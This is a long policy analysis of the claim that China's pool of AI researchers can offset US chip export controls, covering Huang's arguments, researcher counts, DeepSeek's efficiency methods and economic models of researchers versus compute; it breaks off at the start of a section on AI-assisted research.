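# The China AI talent thesis: can researchers offset chip export controls?

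## What the talent thesis claims

The talent thesis is the claim that China's large pool of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers makes up for its limited access to advanced computer chips, so US export controls on those chips and the machines that make them cannot hold Chinese AI back. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released models rivalling American ones in January 2025.

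### The chips and the controls

Developers need chips at every stage of work on an AI model. During training, chips repeatedly adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A developer with more computing power, or compute, can train a larger model or train a model for longer. Researchers also need compute because they usually test a new design by training a trial model and measuring its performance. Running the finished model for users, called inference, requires chips for as long as the model is in use, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once.

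Research is the use of chips that matters most to the talent thesis. Researchers can make up for having less compute only by finding methods that need less of it, and they look for those methods by running experiments on chips.

The US government announced the controls on 7 October 2022 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and the chip rules took effect two weeks later. Nvidia then made weaker chips to fit the limits, including the H800 and, after the government tightened the rules, the H20. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, and on 14 April that this requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In August the government granted licences in exchange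 for 15 per cent of the revenue, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. The rule implementing this decision took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

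Few H200s reached China at first, even though the US allowed their export. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. China's shortage of Nvidia chips is therefore partly due to Beijing's restrictions, which makes it an imperfect test of the American controls.

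### Huang's argument

Two long interviews contain most of the case: Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), from May of that year, and Patel's *Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the other side. Huang does not lay the argument out as a list. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. About half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese.
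2. Most progress in AI has come from better algorithms, more than from better hardware.
3. Researchers who are short of compute respond by finding smarter algorithms.
4. Cheap energy lets China run large numbers of older chips, and these cover the rest of the shortfall.

Huang concludes that the controls cannot stop Chinese AI, and that they cost American firms the Chinese market and the developers in it.

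Huang's claim about the number of researchers changes as he restates it. He told Stratechery that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese". That same month he said that China "has 50%" of them, as quoted in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025), and by October he was saying that about half of them are in China. Only the first version clearly includes Chinese researchers who work abroad. Huang remarked to Stratechery on how many researchers from China work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but researchers in San Francisco or London don't help a lab in Hangzhou make up for a shortage of chips. The accuracy of the figure depends on whom one counts as Chinese and where those people work.

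Huang argues for the importance of algorithms by comparing rates of improvement. He estimates that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips, now yields about 25 per cent a year, and says good computer science can improve performance tenfold. He cites mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of themselves for each piece of text, and new versions of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. Both save compute. But the 25 per cent counts only the gain from better transistors, and developers have also bought far more chips. Patel pointed out in the same conversation that Nvidia was more than tripling the computing power it supplied to the world each year.

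Another of Huang's examples weakens his argument. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform fifty times as well as the earlier Hopper chips, although the transistors improved by only about 75 per cent. The rest of the gain came from computer science, through better chip architecture, networking and software. But customers get most of those improvements by buying Blackwell chips, and the January 2026 rule eased restrictions only on sales of the H200 and similar chips.

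Huang told Patel that the best researchers come up with very smart algorithms "because they're limited in compute". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) had similarly suggested a year earlier that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Huang was more guarded with Stratechery, agreeing that the restrictions had spurred DeepSeek on but adding that he had fully expected China to keep pace anyway. If he was right, scarcity explains less of the researchers' ingenuity than the talent thesis assumes. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can use them with more chips.

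Huang's argument then turns from talent to energy and manufacturing. He says China has so much spare power, with whole data centres standing empty, that it can link four or ten times as many chips and ignore how much electricity they use. Its factories can make chips at 7 nanometres, a manufacturing process several steps behind Nvidia's latest, and Huang calls these "essentially Hopper", the generation on which developers trained most of today's models. He also says that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip maker, shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. Patel replies that spare power is no use without chips to plug into it, and cites estimates that China can produce a tenth as much computing power as the US. They disagree about what China's factories can produce, and production figures can largely settle that.

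The last two premises partly conflict, because Chinese researchers must be short of chips for scarcity to make them inventive, but must have plenty for the controls to fail. Huang reconciled the two by arguing that China has less compute than the US but already has enough to build the kind of models that worry Washington. Patel denied that there is a point at which China has enough, since each additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. He said that a model that can break into computer systems is much more dangerous in a million copies than in a thousand.

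Patel then drew the opposite conclusion from the talent premise. He argued that China's researchers are so good that giving them compute is the frightening part, because compute is what makes a researcher productive. Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers can replace chips, in which case a large pool of them makes the controls futile, or whether researchers and chips make each other more useful, in which case the same pool makes each withheld chip a greater loss to China.

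Huang's complaint about the lost market can still hold even if Patel is right about that. Developers write software for the hardware that most people own, and better software attracts more buyers, which in turn attracts more developers. Huang expects Chinese developers who are shut out of Nvidia's system to write for Huawei's. Because China contributes more openly available models than any other country, he expects the rest of the world to end up with AI that runs best on Chinese hardware. Patel doubted that customers are so closely tied to one company's chips. Anthropic runs its models on three different kinds of chip, and years of iPhone and Tesla sales in China did not stop Chinese phones and cars from dominating. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong raise a further doubt, since Washington cannot restore Nvidia's access to the Chinese market while Beijing is closing it.

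### How much the thesis claims

The weakest version of the thesis is that China will keep advancing despite the controls. Huang believes this. He told Stratechery that anyone who thought banning the H20 would cut off China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed", and Dyos quotes him as saying that researchers without enough Nvidia chips "will use their own". A supporter of the controls can agree with all of this, because a developer can improve every year and still fall further behind. The 2022 announcement aimed to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors, mainly on military grounds, and did not promise that Chinese AI would stop advancing.

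A bolder version holds that talent brings Chinese developers closer to the best American models than their chips alone would allow. Huang's description of China's "army of AI researchers" as its fundamental advantage supports this version too. The policy implications depend on how much talent narrows the gap. China would still have good reason to want the chips if talent made up a tenth of its disadvantage, but much less if it made up nine tenths.

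The controls become pointless as a way of slowing China down only if talent closes the gap completely. Huang came closest to saying this in November 2025, when he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that his reasons were American regulation and Chinese energy subsidies, neither of which concerns researchers. Later that day, he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America".

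Huang has also contradicted the strong version outright. He told Patel that the US is ahead, that it should always be first and have the most compute, and that it has a hundred times as much as anywhere else, a far bigger lead than Patel had suggested. In July 2026 he saw "zero possibility" that Chinese firms would run American ones off the road, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*.

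Huang also insists that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better than Chinese ones. Patel asked whether "better" just meant more compute, and so better models. Huang said that it meant easier to program, and then added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thereby concedes that exports add to China's computing power, and argues instead that the benefits to American industry are worth it. Together, his statements support the two weaker versions of the thesis, plus a commercial judgement about who should supply the Chinese market.

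### Nvidia's interest

Huang has a large financial reason to want the controls lifted. In May 2025 he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia had just written off $5.5 billion of H20 stock and, by his account, given up $15 billion of sales. By October he was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

This is a good reason to check his premises against sources that don't sell chips, and to watch for figures that he rounds up or leaves vague, but it doesn't show that the premises are false. The accuracy of a count of researchers doesn't depend on who quotes it, and a company that spent years selling to Chinese developers may know things about them that its critics don't.

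Nvidia's interests are also mixed, because a chip maker gains little by persuading people that clever algorithms can replace chips. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap model close to the best American ones, it helped trigger a sell-off in Nvidia's shares. Huang replied, according to Axios, that cheaper AI brings in more users and so increases demand for chips. He may well be right, but if efficient models leave developers wanting more chips, then efficiency has not solved Chinese developers' chip shortage.

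### Related views from people who do not sell chips

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, agrees with him about selling chips to China but would keep chip-making equipment out. He argues that the equipment is easier to track than chips and that Washington has its priorities backwards. His position makes sense only if hardware matters a lot, so it doesn't support the talent premises.

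Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, goes further than Huang on policy, but his argument doesn't rely on talent. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he argues that the controls are backfiring because they cut willing Chinese customers off from American suppliers and so help Beijing towards the self-sufficiency it already wants. He also thinks American companies seeking protection from foreign competitors lobbied for the controls, so Nvidia is not the only interested party. Huang wants America to win the AI race, but Mueller denies that there is one and rejects the idea of AI as a weapon.

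Others see talent as central but would keep the controls. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the contest depends more on the cultural and educational conditions that produce engineers than on chips or subsidies, yet it calls export controls "necessary". Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), they describe this as a challenge that export controls and spending on compute "alone cannot fully address". Unlike Huang, who treats Chinese talent as a reason to sell China chips, they still see a role for controls and treat that talent as a reason for the United States to compete harder for researchers.

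## How many of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and where they work

Counts of researchers support Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese" much better than his claim that half work in China. About half of the authors at a leading AI conference took their first degree in China, but only about 37 per cent of all the authors work there. The rest of the China-origin authors work abroad, many of them for American companies and universities, so they do little to offset China's shortage of chips.

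### Authors at one conference

Most of the figures in circulation trace back to *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the first edition of a survey by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank in Chicago. MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference. It recorded each person's first degree, graduate school and current employer, according to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020). The first degree is a rough proxy for nationality. It misses Chinese students who took their first degree abroad and counts foreigners who took theirs in China as Chinese.

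MacroPolo describes these authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 per cent in 2019. But that is a proportion of papers, and nobody knows how many researchers never submit one. The survey measures only who succeeds at one selective conference, so Huang's "half of the world's AI researchers" overgeneralises its result to the whole profession.

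*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that China-origin researchers made up 29 per cent of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, the largest share, ahead of 20 per cent for the United States. Yet 59 per cent of the authors worked at American institutions and only 11 per cent at Chinese ones. Most of the China-origin authors had left China, with MacroPolo finding 56 per cent of them in the United States and 34 per cent in China.

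By the 2022 conference, the China-origin share had reached 47 per cent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). American institutions' share of all authors had fallen to 42 per cent, and Chinese institutions' share had risen to 28 per cent.

China's share was smaller among the most selective group, roughly the top 2 per cent of researchers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024), 26 per cent of this group were of Chinese origin in 2022 and 28 per cent were of American origin. The Chinese share had been about a tenth in 2019. The United States remained by far the most common place for this group to work. A separate list of leading researchers, compiled by a search platform at Tsinghua University in Beijing, put 1,146 (57 per cent) in the United States and 232 (12 per cent) in China in 2022, according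 to Caixin's *China Has Only a Fraction of the U.S.' Top AI Research Talent* (2023).

Huang told Patel that most of the researchers in the AI labs are Chinese, which overstates their share across American institutions as a whole. China-origin researchers made up 38 per cent of the top researchers working in the United States in 2022, up from 27 per cent in 2019, according to *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a New York Times story carried by WRAL TechWire. Americans made up 37 per cent. The Chinese share could be higher at particular companies, which the survey behind these figures doesn't separate out.

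Almost all of the growth in the China-origin share of NeurIPS authors between 2019 and 2022 came from people working in China, the group on which the talent thesis depends. The China-origin share rose by 18 points, and the share working at Chinese institutions rose by 17. China-origin researchers at American institutions were about 16 per cent of all authors in both years (27 per cent of the 59 per cent at American institutions in 2019, and 38 per cent of the 42 per cent there in 2022).

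The Economist repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that half of the researchers had started out in China and that nearly 70 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees were still there, about twice the proportion in 2019. Around 37 per cent of all the researchers worked in China. On these figures, about 35 of every 100 researchers had started out in China and worked there, while about 15 had started out there and worked elsewhere. Very few of the researchers working in China had started out in another country, since those 35 account for nearly all of the 37.

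In *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at the conference in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation in the same group's data, followed by Google.

Estimates of the whole workforce vary much more. The Chinese portal NetEase reposted figures of more than 63,000 AI researchers in the United States and about 52,000 in China. City AM, citing the research-data company Digital Science, says that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Both cannot be right if they define a researcher the same way. Digital Science's count could support Huang's claim that half of AI researchers are in China, but only by including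 many people who have never had a paper at a conference like NeurIPS.

### Most stay in America, but a smaller share go

Several well-known Chinese researchers have left American jobs for China in recent years, which has raised fears of a general exodus. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked whether one was happening by returning to the 2019 sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 were China-origin researchers at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

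The 87 per cent stay rate is compatible with China's growing share of the conference because it covers only researchers who had already reached the United States by 2019. It excludes, for example, a student who finished a first degree in Beijing in 2021 and stayed there for a doctorate. The United States can keep nearly everyone who comes while a growing share of each new graduating class stays in China.

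AI researchers tend to work in the country where they attended graduate school. In the 2022 survey, 80 per cent of those who had attended graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, as did 90 per cent of those who had done so in China, MIT Technology Review reported. By 2025, around three-fifths of those with Chinese first degrees were staying in China for further study, according to City AM.

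Sheehan and Zhuang describe pressures from both countries on where Chinese researchers work. From 2018 the US government restricted student visas, and officials discussed banning Chinese students. Prosecutors brought cases against Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Meanwhile, Chinese companies and universities began to offer the kind of work that researchers once had to move to the US to do.

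The evidence that fewer top researchers now come to America is weaker than the evidence that a smaller proportion do. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022. If China-origin researchers at American institutions remained 16 per cent of authors, their number would have almost doubled, provided that the number of authors per paper did not change much. But Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). That total covers every subject and level, so it is only a loose guide to the supply of AI researchers.

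Returnees explain little of China's growth. Ten people out of a hundred went back over six years, while China's share of authors at a conference more than tripled and the number of accepted papers nearly quadrupled. But these ten were unusually influential, which a headcount doesn't reflect. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before starting Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

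### Who works at DeepSeek

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines who built DeepSeek's models, which national counts can't show. Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a free database of research publications, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found institutional histories for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 had listed an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

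Their update, which the Hoover Institution (2026) published in June, added two later papers and brought the total to 356 authors. The results barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had only Chinese ones. Of the 31 core members, who appear on all seven papers, ten had only Chinese affiliations. The 80 authors with an American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

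The share could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent, depending on how many of the 85 authors without a known affiliation had worked only in China. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because authors in the first study without known affiliations had published very little and were probably junior.

Mistaken identity is a bigger problem. OpenAlex uses software to assign papers to people, and people with common names can end up sharing a profile. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) notes that such errors are especially common for Chinese names, and cites a Xiaohong Chen profile with 19,030 publications. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, reports profiles that list dozens of institutions, many unconnected to the researcher.

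The DeepSeek data shows signs of this. Zegart and Johnston place some current DeepSeek authors at American institutions that include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. They also list Wenfeng Liang among the researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took both of his degrees at Zhejiang University, according to College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, and then went into quantitative finance in China.

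The figures for the core team also look suspect. In the first study, 14 of the 28 core members with known histories had never listed a foreign institution. A year later, the number was 10 of 31. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, and their earlier affiliations can't have changed. A few could have gained a foreign affiliation while working on DeepSeek's models, but changes in the database are a more likely explanation.

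If the database merges a DeepSeek engineer with a namesake in America, it adds foreign institutions to the engineer's record, so the true share of authors with purely Chinese careers may well be higher than 53.5 per cent. The merger also adds the namesake's citations, so bad matching alone would tend to produce the finding that authors with American ties are the most accomplished, although the finding could also be true. The opposite error, splitting one person's work between two profiles, would hide real time abroad.

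These studies conflict less than they may seem to with the popular account, repeated by Brookings, that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's breakthrough model, because a researcher can be affiliated with a foreign university without holding a degree from it. A Chinese doctoral student, for example, can publish under an American university's name while visiting for a year or working there briefly after graduating. Most of the American ties in the first study lasted a single year, too short for a doctorate, so DeepSeek's leading researchers could all hold Chinese degrees even though most of them have a foreign institution on record. "Entirely" is still too strong for the whole author list, since Zegart and Johnston name one author who studied at Purdue University in Indiana and others who trained in Britain, Germany and Singapore.

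Where these people are now matters more to the talent thesis than where they studied. In the first study, 171 of the 201 were at Chinese institutions, and some of the other 30 are probably false matches. DeepSeek is good evidence that China can staff a leading AI company mostly with people trained in China.

### What a count of authors leaves out

Conference counts probably overstate China's strength in AI somewhat. The leading American companies now keep much of their best work secret, so many of the people who train their strongest models publish little and are left out of the counts. Chinese universities give researchers strong career incentives to publish at conferences like NeurIPS. Both effects raise China's share of authors without adding to its ability to build models, though nobody has measured by how much.

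Researchers who publish at NeurIPS work on robotics, climate modelling and protein folding as well as language models, and an expert in one of these may know little about training a large chatbot. According to City AM, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. These students should enlarge the workforce later, but counting them overstates how many experienced researchers China has today. Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, told the New York Times that many of the more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes China had added since 2018 taught applications for industry and manufacturing, with less attention to the technology behind chatbots.

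Citation counts don't settle whether DeepSeek's or OpenAI's researchers are more established. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's staff with the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched. The median was 501 citations for DeepSeek's 31 most consistent contributors and 338 for the OpenAI authors, so they suggest that DeepSeek's central researchers were arguably more established. But this compares DeepSeek's core group with OpenAI's entire list. Across all of DeepSeek's authors, the median was 249, below OpenAI's. A low count can also mean that someone has spent years on work that an employer won't publish.

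The strongest reason for caution is that the United States still led in frontier models and private investment in 2026, even though China had passed it in AI papers, citations and patent filings. The comparison comes from Stanford figures cited in the South China Morning Post's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026).

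## How researchers can save compute, and how far that goes

Researchers save compute by redesigning models and software so that the same chips do more useful work. DeepSeek did this well enough to train, on weakened chips, a model close to the best American ones. But American developers can adopt most of the same methods and have more chips to run them on. A larger research workforce can offset that advantage only if more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and the evidence on this is thin and divided.

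### How DeepSeek-V3 did it

DeepSeek described its methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the internal numbers set by training, on every token. V3 instead divides most of its parameters among small networks called experts. In each layer with experts, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends it to the best eight, while a shared expert handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

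A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken about eighteen times as many.

V3 is less than eighteen times as efficient as a dense model of equal quality, because that model would need far fewer than 671 billion parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier studies, puts the gain from mixture of experts at about twofold. The design doesn't save memory, since the chips must hold all 671 billion parameters in case the router needs them.

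V3 saves memory in its attention mechanism. To generate each new token, a model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It stores them to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation this cache fills much of a chip's memory. V3 instead stores a short compressed list for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. This shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 per cent, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so each chip can serve more users.

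DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can ruin the precision of all the numbers scaled with it. The engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's.

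DeepSeek made the remaining saving in direct response to the export controls. The H800 has slower links to other chips than its unrestricted counterpart, and V3's experts sit on many different chips, so data travels between them constantly. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, under which each chip calculates on one batch of data while it exchanges data for another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. This is the strongest example supporting Huang's premise that a shortage of compute makes researchers inventive, although the schedule also speeds up training on unrestricted chips.

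DeepSeek calculated V3's reported cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it as the price of catching up with America. The main training run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. If the reports were right, the run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips.

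DeepSeek has since concentrated on making models cheaper to run. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when the larger version, V4-Pro, is working with a million tokens of text, it needs 27 per cent as many operations for each new token as the earlier V3.2, and its cache is 10 per cent of the size. V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, reads only the most relevant ones. It also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. The savings are smaller on short texts, but AI agents that work for hours on one task produce very long ones. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported further cuts in running costs.

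### Why an efficiency lead is hard to keep

Effective compute combines chips and algorithms in one measure, E = A × C, where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Suppose China has one seventh as much compute as the United States, in line with recent estimates. Its developers would need algorithms seven times as efficient as American ones to match American effective compute. If efficiency triples every year, a sevenfold gain takes ln 7 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.77 years, so Chinese developers would need methods today that American developers won't have for about 21 months.

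The yearly rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six, based on a 2024 study, which would make the necessary lead 13 to 34 months. A newer study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), compared the training compute of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. That period of roughly 20 months is very close to the lead in the example.

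Nobody has shown that Chinese developers have such a lead, and they would struggle to keep one while publishing their methods. If DeepSeek doubles its efficiency and American companies adopt the same method, effective compute doubles on both sides and the ratio between them stays at one seventh. Chinese developers borrow methods too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations behind V3, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. Chinese companies could publish less, but Amodei argues that every leading developer regularly finds such improvements, so American costs would have fallen at the usual rate without any copying.

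Mertens and colleagues also estimated how efficiently each company uses compute, after adjusting for release date. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft 60.5 times. The comparison favours companies that specialise in small models, and the measure includes everything that raises a score for a given amount of compute, such as better data or learning from a stronger model. Even so, nothing in these estimates indicates that DeepSeek was far ahead of its large competitors in early 2025.

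Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also argues that developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models instead of cutting their spending. If a method halves the cost of a given level of ability, a company can buy more ability with its old budget. Better models are so valuable that companies keep spending as much as they can afford, so a company with more chips gets more out of the same discovery.

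Amodei thought V3 was an ordinary step in the fall of training costs, which he guessed was about fourfold a year. V3 came out nearly a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he judged that its weaker performance accounted for another factor of two, so a training cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which is consistent with that ratio. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, and both the fourfold rate and the factor of two are his own guesses. But DeepSeek has since put its savings into a larger model, as he predicted. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the same rule comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as V3. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4 still trailed the best American models by three to six months in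 reasoning.

Efficiency gains help a developer match an existing model much more than they help it build the best one. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the top models, whose training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period studied. But among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell by a factor of 50. Good researchers can therefore keep a country with few chips close behind the leaders, which is the more modest form of the talent thesis. To overtake the leaders, the country would need efficiency gains that its rivals did not copy or discover themselves.

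### Whether more researchers can replace chips

The talent thesis needs China's researchers to find improvements faster than American ones do, despite having fewer chips to experiment on. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

Y = [½L^ρ + ½C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is the number of researchers and C is the compute they have for research. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. In this example, the United States has L = 1 and C = 1, so its output is 1. China has twice as many researchers, a generous assumption given the conference counts, and one seventh of the compute.

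| Elasticity (σ) | China's research output | Researchers China needs to match the US |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.07 | 1.9 times as many |
| 1 | 0.53 | 7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | No number is enough |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise China's output only to 0.29, because compute would limit it. This assumes equal weights on researchers and compute, and a heavier weight on researchers would help China. But the elasticity determines whether a large workforce can make up for the missing chips at all.

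Patel replied to Huang that compute makes good researchers more productive, and the formula also makes this point precise. Unless researchers and compute are perfect substitutes, adding researchers raises the value of each extra chip. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers makes an extra unit of compute 41 per cent more valuable to research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute can substitute for people. The paper's estimate was 2.58. In the example above, that elasticity gives China an output of 0.87, so even with this favourable figure,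 twice the researchers would not bring China to parity.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs a larger trial run, and the price of such a run rose faster than wages. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless they can also run more experiments.

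The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second model, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance. The first model has a different weakness. Accounting for the size of the companies' AI models changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first model were correct.

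Barnett's study gives the talent thesis more support. Barnett traced 36 innovations used in V3 and in Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, to the papers that introduced them, and estimated the compute behind each paper's experiments. About half the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, the chip that the H800 was based on. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, trained each model on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

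These figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model, and any methods American companies have kept secret. The hardware required for a typical innovation is also roughly doubling each year. The median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 on that trend, but DeepSeek already had twice that many H800s in the cluster that trained V3. Chinese companies clearly have enough hardware to invent methods of the kind Barnett counted.

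Gundlach and colleagues found a reason why the most valuable methods may be different. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. But the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with model size. It was about eightfold at the easiest performance target they compared and 29-fold at a harder one, and they extrapolate it to several hundredfold at 2023 levels of compute. They estimate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, measured logarithmically.

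An improvement like this can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a laboratory with few chips may discard it. The finding covers nothing invented after 2023 and relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Chinese developers can already exploit the transformer's advantage in full, because the training run for DeepSeek's V3 was about 250 times the size of the one that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. But they risk missing the next such method if its advantage appears only in experiments too large for them to run.

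### When AI does the research

All these comparisons assume that researchers are human, but AI systems now do part of the work, so compute can be used for research labour as well as experiments. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as L = H + AK/c, where H is the human workforce, K is the compute for running AI researchers and c is the compute each one needs.

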